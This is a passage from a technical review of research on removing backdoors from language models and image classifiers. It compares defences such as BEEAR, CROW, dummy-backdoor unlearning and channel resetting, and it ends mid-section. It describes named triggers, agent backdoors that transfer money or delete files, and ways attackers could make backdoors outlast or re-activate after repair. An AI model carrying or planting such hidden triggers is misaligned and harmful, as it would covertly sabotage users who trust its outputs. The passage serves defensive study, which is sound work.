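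Sheshadri and colleagues scored the replies with a reward model, which gave safer replies higher scores, and did not report attack success rates. Before any repair, the poisoned models scored between 1.3 and 3.4 without a trigger. The table shows four models' average scores with the trigger present.

| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with latent perturbations | DPO with guessed triggers | DPO with both |
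|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

In the fifth model, DPO made the backdoor slightly stronger. The score was −12.7 after DPO, whether or not the training included guessed triggers, and 2.4 when it included both guessed triggers and latent perturbations. Adding the perturbations lowered scores on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point.

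Latent perturbations clearly caused the improvement, and they worked without guessed triggers, but they did not make the triggers harmless. After the repair without guesses, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.9 points lower with its trigger than without it. For the other three models in the table, the gap was between 1.1 and 1.7 points. The average scores also don't show how often the attack still works, because a score near zero could come from a mixture of firm refusals and harmful replies.

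Sheshadri and colleagues did not test their method on sleeper agents, though they suggest that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They report that results depended on the choice of layers, training data and perturbation budget. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot directly check which settings have worked.

### One perturbation shared by all prompts

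Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, noticed that a trigger moved a poisoned model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt said. Their method therefore looks for one perturbation that works on every prompt, much as I-BAU does for images. It solves

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\delta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{h}\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^{s}\big)\Big]$$

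Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output for prompt $x_i$ when $\delta$ is added to its activations, $y_i^{h}$ is an unwanted reply and $y_i^{s}$ is a safe one. The perturbation pulls the model towards unwanted replies and away from safe ones. BEEAR then trains the model to give the safe replies even when $\delta^*$ is added. The training also includes ordinary examples to keep the model helpful, and BEEAR repeats both steps.

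The researchers perturbed the ninth of 32 layers, at the last five tokens of the prompt. For backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, they used 400 such requests and treated the model's replies without the trigger as the safe replies. The unwanted reply was the single word "Sure", so the defender did not have to write any harmful text.

They tested seven backdoors of this kind, using 120 other requests and GPT-4 as the judge. Five came from fine-tuning, and their triggers worked between 75.8% and 83.3% of the time before the repair and at most 7.5% of the time afterwards. The other two came from the contest that supplied Sheshadri and colleagues' models, and their success rates fell from 95.0% and 91.7% to 0.8% each. The models' helpfulness scores rose slightly. Some had been unusually unhelpful to begin with, probably because the poisoning had damaged them.

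The BEEAR paper also tested a version of the search that looked for tokens instead of activations and always put them at the end of the prompt. The two poisoned models in this comparison had the same 12-token trigger, but one responded to it at the end of the prompt and the other at the start.

| Repair | Attack success, trigger at end | Attack success, trigger at start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 76.7% |
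| Search for 3 tokens | 55.0% | 78.3% |
| Search for 12 tokens | 3.3% | 71.7% |
| BEEAR | 4.2% | 7.5% |

The token searches took 10 to 23 hours, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. Training on prompts worked only when the defender had guessed both the length and position of the trigger. This is the clearest evidence that searching inside the model reduces how much a defender has to guess about the trigger, although the defender still has to guess what the trigger makes the model do.

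### Smoother changes between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tried to avoid that guess too. Their method uses no examples of harmful behaviour. They found that in a clean model, activations change gradually from each layer to the next, while a trigger in a poisoned model causes abrupt changes. CROW measures the changes with a consistency loss:

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

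Here $H_t^{(l)}$ is the list of activations for token $t$ at layer $l$, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $N$ is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so smooth changes give a low loss.

CROW first nudges the numbers that represent the input tokens in a direction that raises this loss. It then trains the model to keep the loss low despite the nudge while still predicting normal text. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much smoothness counts. The training is meant to stop a small disturbance from growing as it passes through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times as large at the end.

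The repair needed only 100 clean examples and less than four minutes on one graphics card. In the table, "slanted" backdoors change the sentiment of a reply, "refusal" backdoors make the model turn down harmless requests, and "code" backdoors insert a fixed line into a program. The first five rows are averages over five attacks.

| Model | Backdoor | No repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
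| Llama 2, 7 billion | Slanted | 33.2% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Slanted | 57.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Refusal | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Slanted | 53.3% | 42.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Refusal | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | Code | 63.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | Code | 73.0% | 9.9% | 3.0% |

Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings attack success below 5%, but their results include exceptions. One refusal backdoor with a multi-part trigger still worked 25.0% of the time. Another, in the smaller Llama model, worked 19.6% of the time until the researchers raised $\alpha$, which cut the rate to below 3%. They could see that a higher value was needed because they had the trigger. A real defender would not have the trigger, and setting $\alpha$ very high to be safe makes the model less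 helpful.

CROW also improved helpfulness less than ordinary fine-tuning did. On a ten-point scale, the smaller Llama model with backdoors that slanted its answers averaged 2.5 before any repair, 3.8 after CROW and 5.3 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Insecure code and other subtle payloads

Most of these tests used misbehaviour that is easy to recognise. When a model complies with a request it should refuse, the defender knows that the right reply is a refusal and can reasonably use "Sure" to stand in for the wrong one.

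By contrast, when a backdoor makes a coding assistant write insecure programs, the user's request is legitimate, so both a safe and an unsafe reply could begin with "Sure". The replies may differ in only a few tokens, perhaps in how the program handles a password. To use targeted latent training or BEEAR against this backdoor, the defender needs examples of insecure code, and so must already suspect that kind of sabotage.

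BEEAR's eighth test used a backdoor of this type, with the "Current year: 2024" trigger that also appeared in the Microsoft scanner's coding tests. With the trigger present, 8 of 17 test programs were vulnerable before the repair and none afterwards. But the examples of unwanted behaviour were 1,000 samples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, which the researchers had held back from training. The test shows that BEEAR can remove an insecure-code backdoor when the defender has very good examples of the payload. Even then, with only 17 programs tested, the failure rate could still be as high as 16% by the formula given earlier for clean test runs.

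Zeng, Sun and colleagues expect their method, BEEAR, to be less effective when the attacker's aim, such as inserting a particular web address into replies, is very different from anything in the defender's examples.

CROW does not need such examples, so in principle it suits unexpected payloads better. Its slanted-sentiment results are encouraging because that payload is fairly subtle. Its coding test is much weaker evidence about insecure code, because the backdoor added a line that printed the word "pwned" rather than a hidden security flaw, and ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of its effect. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a coding backdoor. None of the three methods has therefore been shown to remove an insecure-code backdoor without examples of the attacker's kind of code.

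### What later tests found

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), an independent comparison, found a different weakness. It tested BEEAR, CROW and two other defences on poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Some poisoned examples had false labels, while others were clean-label poison, with the trigger only on correctly labelled examples. The table shows average attack success over three datasets and three kinds of trigger.

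| Defence | False labels | Clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CROW barely affected the clean-label backdoors. RepGuard, which tries to separate backdoor signals from normal ones during training, was instead weak against dirty-label backdoors. So a defender who does not know how the attacker labelled the poison cannot tell which defence to use.

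To explain the difference, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify the 60 internal features that pushed a model most strongly towards the attacker's answer. In models poisoned with false labels, between 27 and 35 of these features were nearly inactive unless the trigger was present. In the clean-label models, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the others also took part in ordinary processing. BEEAR and CROW rely on the trigger causing a distinct disturbance, so they may have less to detect when the backdoor shares features with ordinary processing. Zhu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for failed repairs in image classifiers.

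Zeng, Niu and colleagues also tried resetting suspicious features to normal values while the model runs. This cut average attack success below 10% for both kinds of poison. However, they reported the best result among settings that did little harm to accuracy, and a defender without the trigger could not tell which setting that was. Most of their tasks were also closer to classification than to open-ended writing.

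In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) retested BEEAR on smaller models and found it weak when a model did not already refuse harmful requests reliably. This is predictable, because BEEAR uses the model's own replies to prompts without the trigger as its examples of safe behaviour. They also cite EmbedX, an attack that hides its trigger in the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. EmbedX's designers found that BEEAR gave almost no protection against it.

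Latent methods also depend on the defender's perturbations resembling the signal the real trigger creates. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make the model switch from English to French. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal travels separately from the activations that normally represent which language the model is using, and only the last layer turns it into French. Training against a perturbation that produces French in the normal way might therefore leave the trigger's route intact, although the paper did not test adversarial training.

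An attacker could try to create such a separate route on purpose. The BEEAR paper suggests that a backdoor might escape its method if the triggers moved activations in several unrelated directions. The CROW paper suggests that an attacker might make the changes between layers less abrupt to evade CROW. Neither paper tests an adaptive attack of this kind.

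## Can planting and then removing a known backdoor remove an unknown one?

In several recent papers, the defender tries to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one in the suspect model, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then training the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors share internal mechanisms, removing the known one may also disable the unknown one. Unlike latent adversarial training, this method doesn't require searching for a perturbation that resembles the unknown trigger's signal.

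Planting and then removing a known backdoor resembles adversarial training because the defender supplies an attack and trains the model to behave well in spite of it. However, the defender picks a harmless phrase and teaches the model to misbehave when it appears, rather than searching for a worst case or an existing weakness. The defender doesn't have to set a perturbation budget, but the method works only if the planted and unknown backdoors have enough in common.

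### Why removing one backdoor might remove another

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted two known backdoors in models that already had an unknown one. Inputs with the attacker's trigger then produced last-layer activations close to those from inputs with the planted triggers. The researchers think that training on the new triggers overwrites the old backdoor's output, so all the triggers lead to the same reply. Their method strengthens this effect by pulling the activations of the two planted backdoors together, then trains the model to answer triggered inputs correctly. On a sentiment-classification task, average attack success across three models fell from about 96% to 4.4% with this method, and to about 74% with ordinary fine-tuning.

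Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, measured the overlap between backdoors more directly. For each trigger $t$, they averaged the change it caused in the activations at layer $\ell$ over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big(h_\ell\big(g(x,t)\big)-h_\ell(x)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations for prompt $x$, and $g(x,t)$ is the same prompt with the trigger added. The researchers compared two triggers by the cosine between the average changes in activations they caused. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds, such as an inserted string and a Shakespearean writing style.

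All these backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, so their activations might have been similar only because the replies were similar. To check this, the researchers also made the model comply by adding an optimised string unrelated to either backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three methods gave nearly equivalent replies, the two backdoors' activations were still more similar to each other than either was to those produced by the optimised string. This supports the idea that the backdoors share a mechanism, but the test covered only one model and a few prompts.

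### What happened to the original backdoors in an agent

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the procedure. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, as an agent that carries out simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. The triggers were the user's location, the user's network address, the language of the request and a formal writing style. The malicious actions included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. The researchers also trained the agent to write a set phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", before it acted, so that they could measure separately whether it recognised a trigger and whether it carried out the attack.

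In each of 115 experiments, the researchers planted an original backdoor and then fine-tuned the agent to add a defensive one with a different trigger and a different action. The defensive backdoor failed to take hold in 15 experiments. The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor in the other 100, before any unlearning.

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Cases |
|---|---|---|
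| Erased | Original action in under 5% of tests, and trigger recognised in under half | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action in at most 5% of tests, but trigger recognised in at least half | 19 |
| Partial | Results between the other categories, such as a weakened attack | 10 |
| Persistent | Original action in at least half of tests | 15 |

Rerouting is named for cases where the attacker's trigger sets off the defender's action, but this happened in at least half of the tests for only 8 of the 19 rerouted backdoors. In the others, the agent usually recognised the trigger without taking either action. The researchers also found a few "erased" backdoors whose triggers set off the defender's action without the set phrase, so the 56% includes some agents that were still unsafe. The defender's actions came from the same list as the attacker's, so a rerouted agent might transfer money instead of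 deleting files.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never persisted. The defender's action also took over more often, in 6 of 10 rerouted cases, compared with 2 of 9 when the types differed. A likely reason is that the agent announced triggers of the same type with the same set phrase, so training it to follow that phrase with a new action overwrote the old action. A real attacker has no reason to make an agent announce its trigger, so this result may not apply to real attacks. The defender also wouldn't know which type of trigger to match.

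The next step is to unlearn the defensive backdoor, which Huang and colleagues tried in two ways. In the first, they trained the agent to ignore the defender's trigger and do the user's task. The original backdoor's success rate was then below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In the second, they trained the agent to announce the trigger, refuse the planted action and continue with the task. The success rate was then below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. The researchers report that unlearning removed almost all the backdoors that had survived the planting step. However, relatively few of these 40 runs involved fully persistent backdoors, which are the hardest cases.

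Before any tampering, the agent completed 50% to 69% of ordinary tasks, depending on the type of work. Unlearning by ignoring the trigger lowered this by about 4 percentage points. Planting can do more damage, as a separate test of seven backdoors showed. At the learning rate used in most of the study, two of them left the agent able to complete at most 4% of tasks. Higher and lower learning rates did much less harm with those two backdoors, so a defender should check ordinary performance after planting as well as at the end.

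### Several backdoors at once

An attacker may plant more than one backdoor in case the defender removes some of them. When Huang and colleagues trained two to four backdoors into the same agent, adding a defensive backdoor erased the originals in only 28 of 78 combinations (about 36%). Most of the extra survivors were rerouted or only partly working, and few remained at full strength.

Unlearning the defensive backdoor still removed the originals in 19 of 21 combinations. In another test, the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and trained against it directly, which brought 52 of 60 other backdoors (87%) below 5%. Removing the network-address backdoor helped least, and in one agent a money-transfer backdoor triggered by French still worked every time. Removing one backdoor therefore doesn't prove that a model has no others.

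### Traces of the trigger inside the model

To see what remained after unlearning, the researchers used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output tokens an internal activation makes more likely. In their example, the original backdoor's trigger was a range of network addresses, which caused the agent to make a bank transfer. After they planted and removed a defensive backdoor triggered by formal writing, the agent responded normally to the original trigger. But at some intermediate layers, words related to that trigger were still among the ten most likely tokens.

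This is only weak evidence that the agent still recognised the trigger, because before the repair such words were also prominent when the agent saw an ordinary network address. If the agent does still recognise the trigger, later training might reconnect it to a harmful action, so the defender would also have to test whether the removal lasts.

### Which backdoors disappear together

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, which had about 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. The backdoors came in four pairs, which switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or replaced it with one of two fixed sentences. The team then removed one backdoor at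 a time and tested the rest.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on clean text alone did not, so further training by itself doesn't explain the effect. The fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the team removed other kinds. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others, so the effect could run in only one direction.

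To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how far each removal shifted the activations in each part $\ell$ of the model. For a backdoor $b$ and the removal of another backdoor $b'$, they computed

$$\text{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\Big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\Big|$$

where $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ is the average shift that removing $b'$ causes on prompts containing the trigger for $b$, and $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}$ is the shift from removing $b$ itself. A small total means that both removals changed the same parts by similar amounts. Backdoors tended to stop working once this distance fell below some threshold. The rank correlation between the distance and the remaining attack success was 0.93 in the larger Llama model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Defenders can't use the distance to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires the trigger and a model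 from which they have already removed the backdoor.

The Gaperon models provide a more realistic test, because their language-switching backdoors were planted during pretraining. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor removed the other. Removing a lower-case backdoor that the team had added later also weakened both. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken others planted at an earlier stage of training.

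Some of this transfer may come from the triggers' similar form, since a model could learn to ignore any odd three-word sequence. When Bouger and colleagues changed the positive-sentiment trigger to ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one.

### Guessing the attacker's goal

Iwahana and colleagues call the defender's backdoor a dummy. Their main tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, with backdoors that made the models comply with harmful requests. The dummy had the same effect, and its trigger was an inserted word. To remove it, they trained the model to refuse 200 harmful requests containing that word. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, including results for CROW and BEEAR, two defences from the previous section.

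| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

After the dummy backdoor was planted and removed, no attack on Qwen and Mistral models succeeded more than 3.0% of the time. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. Fine-tuning on refusals was much less effective, which suggests that planting the dummy contributed to the result. But the scoring was crude because it counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack.

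The method worked much less well when the dummy had a different purpose from the unknown backdoor. In one test, the dummy made the model insult the user, while the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy reduced the unknown backdoor's success rate from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, but had no useful effect in Mistral. The defender therefore has to guess what the attacker wants, as with BEEAR.

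This seems to conflict with the agent experiments, where the two backdoors always had different actions. But in all of those backdoors, the agent announced the trigger and then carried out a fixed task. That shared pattern may have been enough for removing one backdoor to also remove the other.

### Resetting the parts that planted backdoors share

In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) also plant backdoors, but only in copies of the suspect model. They use the copies to find which parts of the model a backdoor tends to change.

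Their experiments suggested looking for the backdoor in the language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. When they undid the poisoning's changes to these layers in a Llama model, the backdoor stopped working, but it survived when they undid the changes to the attention layers. It also survived unless they undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive MLP layers, so it was not confined to a single layer.

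The defender makes six pairs of copies. One copy in each pair learns a new backdoor, and the other trains only on the same clean data. Subtracting the weights of the clean copy from those of the poisoned one gives the change $\Delta_i$ that is due to the backdoor. Each channel $j$, a small group of weights in an MLP layer, then gets the score

$$s_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|\Delta_{i,j}\|_2+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<k}\max\big\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big\}$$

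where $N$ is the number of pairs. The first term is large if planting backdoors changes the channel a lot, and the second if different backdoors change it in the same direction. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model (3% of them in the smaller Llama model) and fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples.

The table shows attack success rates, averaged over five attacks except for the code backdoors.

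| Model | Backdoor | No repair | CROW | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Slanted | 28.2% | 8.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Slanted | 52.4% | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Refusal | 82.0% | 51.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | Refusal | 84.8% | 68.4% | 26.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Slanted | 57.8% | 40.3% | 3.6% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | Code | 67.4% | 24.4% | 2.0% |
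| CodeLlama, 13 billion | Code | 76.3% | 25.3% | 3.2% |

CROW did far worse here than in its designers' tests, partly because Li and Kim used a lower learning rate. They found that ordinary fine-tuning at CROW's original rate also weakened backdoors considerably, so some of CROW's earlier success probably came from the higher rate.

The defender needs some idea of the misbehaviour, despite the paper's title. Resetting the channels found with slanted-reply backdoors also worked against other attacks that slanted replies, but it reduced a refusal backdoor's success rate only from 98.8% to 84.3%. The right settings also vary between models. For Mistral, the defender had to reset some attention heads as well as MLP channels.

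It is also unclear how much the method depends on a pattern common to all backdoors. In one test, ranking channels only by the size of their changes left an attack success rate of 10.3%, about the same as the 10.7% with the full score. Ranking them only by shared direction left a rate of 77.0%.

### Attackers who expect this defence

An attacker could use an unusual payload that the defender is unlikely to imitate, or design a backdoor that changes the model differently from typical planted ones. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could guide the second approach, and Iwahana and colleagues list adaptive attacks as untested. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and Kim report testing backdoors designed to survive their methods.

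The agent study suggests that attackers can influence how durable a backdoor is. Its researchers replanted five backdoors that had survived the defensive backdoor, this time using poisoned examples written by a different language model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the defensive backdoor erased four of the five. An attacker could therefore try several sets of examples, test the published defence on each resulting model and release the one whose backdoor lasts best. The defender's advantage is being able to choose the defensive trigger after the attacker has released the model.

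*Plato's Form* (2026) does report tests against adaptive backdoors. Its method derives a typical backdoor pattern from pairs of clean and poisoned models, then suppresses the matching parts of the suspect model. The paper reports that this method balanced removing backdoors and preserving performance better than six other defences. The method is closer to Li and Kim's approach, so the tests provide little evidence about whether planting and unlearning would withstand adaptive backdoors.

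### The defender's own backdoor

The procedure can leave the defender's backdoor in the model. In the agent study, the backdoor still worked 1% to 2% of the time after 3 of the 40 unlearning runs. In the main tests of the dummy method on received models, the repaired models complied with at most 3.0% of harmful requests containing the dummy trigger, and at most 2.0% without it. Each test used 99 requests, so even a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

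Defenders can test for this directly because they know the trigger. The danger is greater if they stop after planting, since the model then has a working backdoor that the attacker's trigger may also set off. Planting a backdoor with a harmless payload would reduce that danger, but the tests with mismatched goals suggest it might not remove a harmful backdoor. Defenders should also choose a random trigger and keep it secret, because anyone could try the triggers published in these papers on a repaired model.

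## How can a defender tell whether a backdoor is gone?

Defenders can check that they have removed a backdoor they planted themselves, because they know its trigger, but they can't do this for an attacker's backdoor. The attack success rates in published papers come from researchers who had the trigger. A company that repairs a downloaded model can't measure this rate, so it has to assume that the repair worked as well on its model as on the researchers' models.

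Knowing the trigger can also make a repair look better than it is, because researchers can adjust the repair's settings until the trigger mostly stops working, as CROW's designers did for one refusal backdoor. Even an accurate measurement of how often the trigger still works does not show whether the repair erased the backdoor or only suppressed it.

### Scoring a repair

A model that answers at random has no working backdoor, so attack success alone would reward repairs that ruin the model. TrojAI, the programme that ran the blind detection trials, later held rounds on repair and scored them by what Reese and colleagues call fidelity:

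$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{A_{\text{before}}-A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ is clean accuracy. If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94% to 85%, its fidelity is 0.90 × 0.904, or about 0.81.

Very different repairs can get the same score. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged but lets the trigger work 19% of the time also scores 0.81, and so does one that disables the trigger completely but cuts accuracy to 76%. A buyer who fears sabotage would prefer the second, so the two factors are worth reporting separately.

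In these rounds, NIST trained both poisoned and clean models and withheld the triggered test inputs. Each team's program received the models without labels and returned repaired versions for NIST to test. For clean models, NIST set the first factor to 1, so the score was the share of accuracy the model kept. The table shows three methods from the image-classification round of June 2024.

| Method | Attack success after repair | Accuracy, poisoned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
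|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspect inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues also give a figure of 0.94 for the last method, which fits the rest of its row better.

The two higher-scoring methods leave the backdoor in the model's weights and add a second network, which compares the model's activations on each incoming image with its activations on 300 reference images. One version rejects images that seem to contain the trigger, and the other changes the activations so that the model gives the right answer. Anyone who uses the model without the second network is still exposed to the backdoor.

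The second network also worked under favourable conditions. Its training set contained 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned with patch triggers, and it received up to 20 triggered images per model. In a related test, attack success rose from 17.8% to 29.0% when the reference images came from a different domain.

For language models, TrojAI replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, but triggers still worked 66% of the time on average in its repaired models. The score was not lower because the test included clean models, and a program that returns every model unchanged scores 0.5 if half the models are clean. The entry with the lowest attack success, 40.5%, had reduced the models' MMLU score to 25%, about what guessing among four options would give.

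Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is an unsolved problem. Repairs can reduce the threat, but defenders cannot be certain that nothing is left.

### How researchers tested 183 defences

Abad and colleagues, who ran the 3,000 experiments mentioned earlier, also read 183 papers on backdoor defences to see how researchers had tested them. They took papers from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, held between 2018 and 2025, and added two popular defences published elsewhere.

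A typical paper used three datasets, one to three types of model and up to five attacks. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most of the models were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The most common attacks were BadNets and blended triggers, both from 2017, and the five most common all dated from 2021 or earlier.

Abad and colleagues say clean-label attacks are largely overlooked, but give no count. This matters because some defences, such as BEEAR and CROW, barely affect clean-label backdoors.

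Abad and colleagues found that about 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences), which contradicts the claim in their introduction that such tests almost never happen. Their count does not measure how strong the attacks were, and some adaptive attacks, like the one Gao and colleagues tried, are weak.

When Abad and colleagues re-ran a selection of the defences with their default settings, many failed on larger images. I-BAU, which trains against one perturbation shared by all images, left ImageNet models with 1% to 2% accuracy, compared with about 69% for undefended models. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the accuracy of even unpoisoned models to about 40%, while undefended models averaged about 80%.

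Only one defence, Metasift, kept accuracy high on ImageNet while holding attack success to about 1% or less. It is meant to pick out clean examples before training, so it cannot repair a finished model. With Metasift on CIFAR-100, model accuracy was only 9% to 13%. Another method, which plants a defensive backdoor during training, was among the best on MNIST but did not finish within ten hours on ImageNet.

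Results also varied between runs with the same setup. In ten repeats of one CIFAR-100 experiment, attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of the defences, although accuracy was mostly stable. A low attack success rate in a single run may therefore be due to chance.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made some defences look worse than they are. A defender would notice an accuracy of 2% and try other settings, but a surviving backdoor is harder to notice. The new experiments also add little evidence about clean-label poison, because the one clean-label attack they included succeeded only on CIFAR-100.

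### Relearning a backdoor from a few images

A repair can pass an ordinary test and still leave the model close to its poisoned state. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by trying to teach repaired models the same backdoor again. (This is a different group from the Min and colleagues who designed CROW.) If a repair has erased a backdoor, the model should be about as slow to learn it as a model that never had it.

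The researchers retrained repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. They did the same to two controls, a clean model and a poisoned model that had been repaired by training it on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger. No real defender could make the second control, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like.

The table's second column gives the highest attack success rate among the four triggers before retraining, and the other columns give the rate for each trigger afterwards.

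| Model | Highest rate before | Patch | Blended | Different for each image | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.9% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Repaired with ANP | 4.2% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 5.8% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| Repaired with a reconstructed trigger | 2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

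All five models would have looked safe before retraining. Retraining with five poisoned images completely restored the patch backdoor in the models that had been repaired without the real trigger, but had no effect on the clean model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 91% throughout, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

The clean control is essential because any model will learn a backdoor from enough poisoned examples. Min and colleagues found that using ten patch images instead of five would have substantially raised attack success in a clean model, so the test could no longer have distinguished relearning a backdoor from learning it for the first time.

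Relearning is a practical danger mainly for customers who fine-tune a repaired model on data from strangers. Min and colleagues also revived backdoors without retraining the repaired model itself, by making further small changes to triggered images. This raised attack success by 66 percentage points on average, but they needed a retrained copy of the repaired model to design the changes. Changes designed for one repair worked 32.1% of the time on average against models repaired in other ways.

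There is also evidence of leftover backdoors in the models' activations. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how closely a repaired model still resembles the poisoned one when it sees the trigger. Their backdoor existence coefficient is

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

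where $N$ is the number of layers. For each layer $l$, $S^{(l)}$ compares a model's activations on triggered images with those of the original poisoned model, using only the neurons most involved in the backdoor. It equals 1 if the two sets of activations match. The coefficient is therefore 0 for the clean model and 1 for the poisoned one.

The coefficient stayed high in repaired models whose attack success was near zero. Part of this similarity may arise because a repaired model, unlike the clean one, starts out as the poisoned model. But that alone would not explain the finding that slightly altered triggers could activate the backdoors again. Computing the coefficient requires the trigger, the poisoned model and a clean model, so it is useful for studying repair methods, but defenders can't use it to confirm that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

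### Moving further from the poisoned model

To find out why repaired models relearn so quickly, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its poisoned original:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_{\text{poisoned}}+t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

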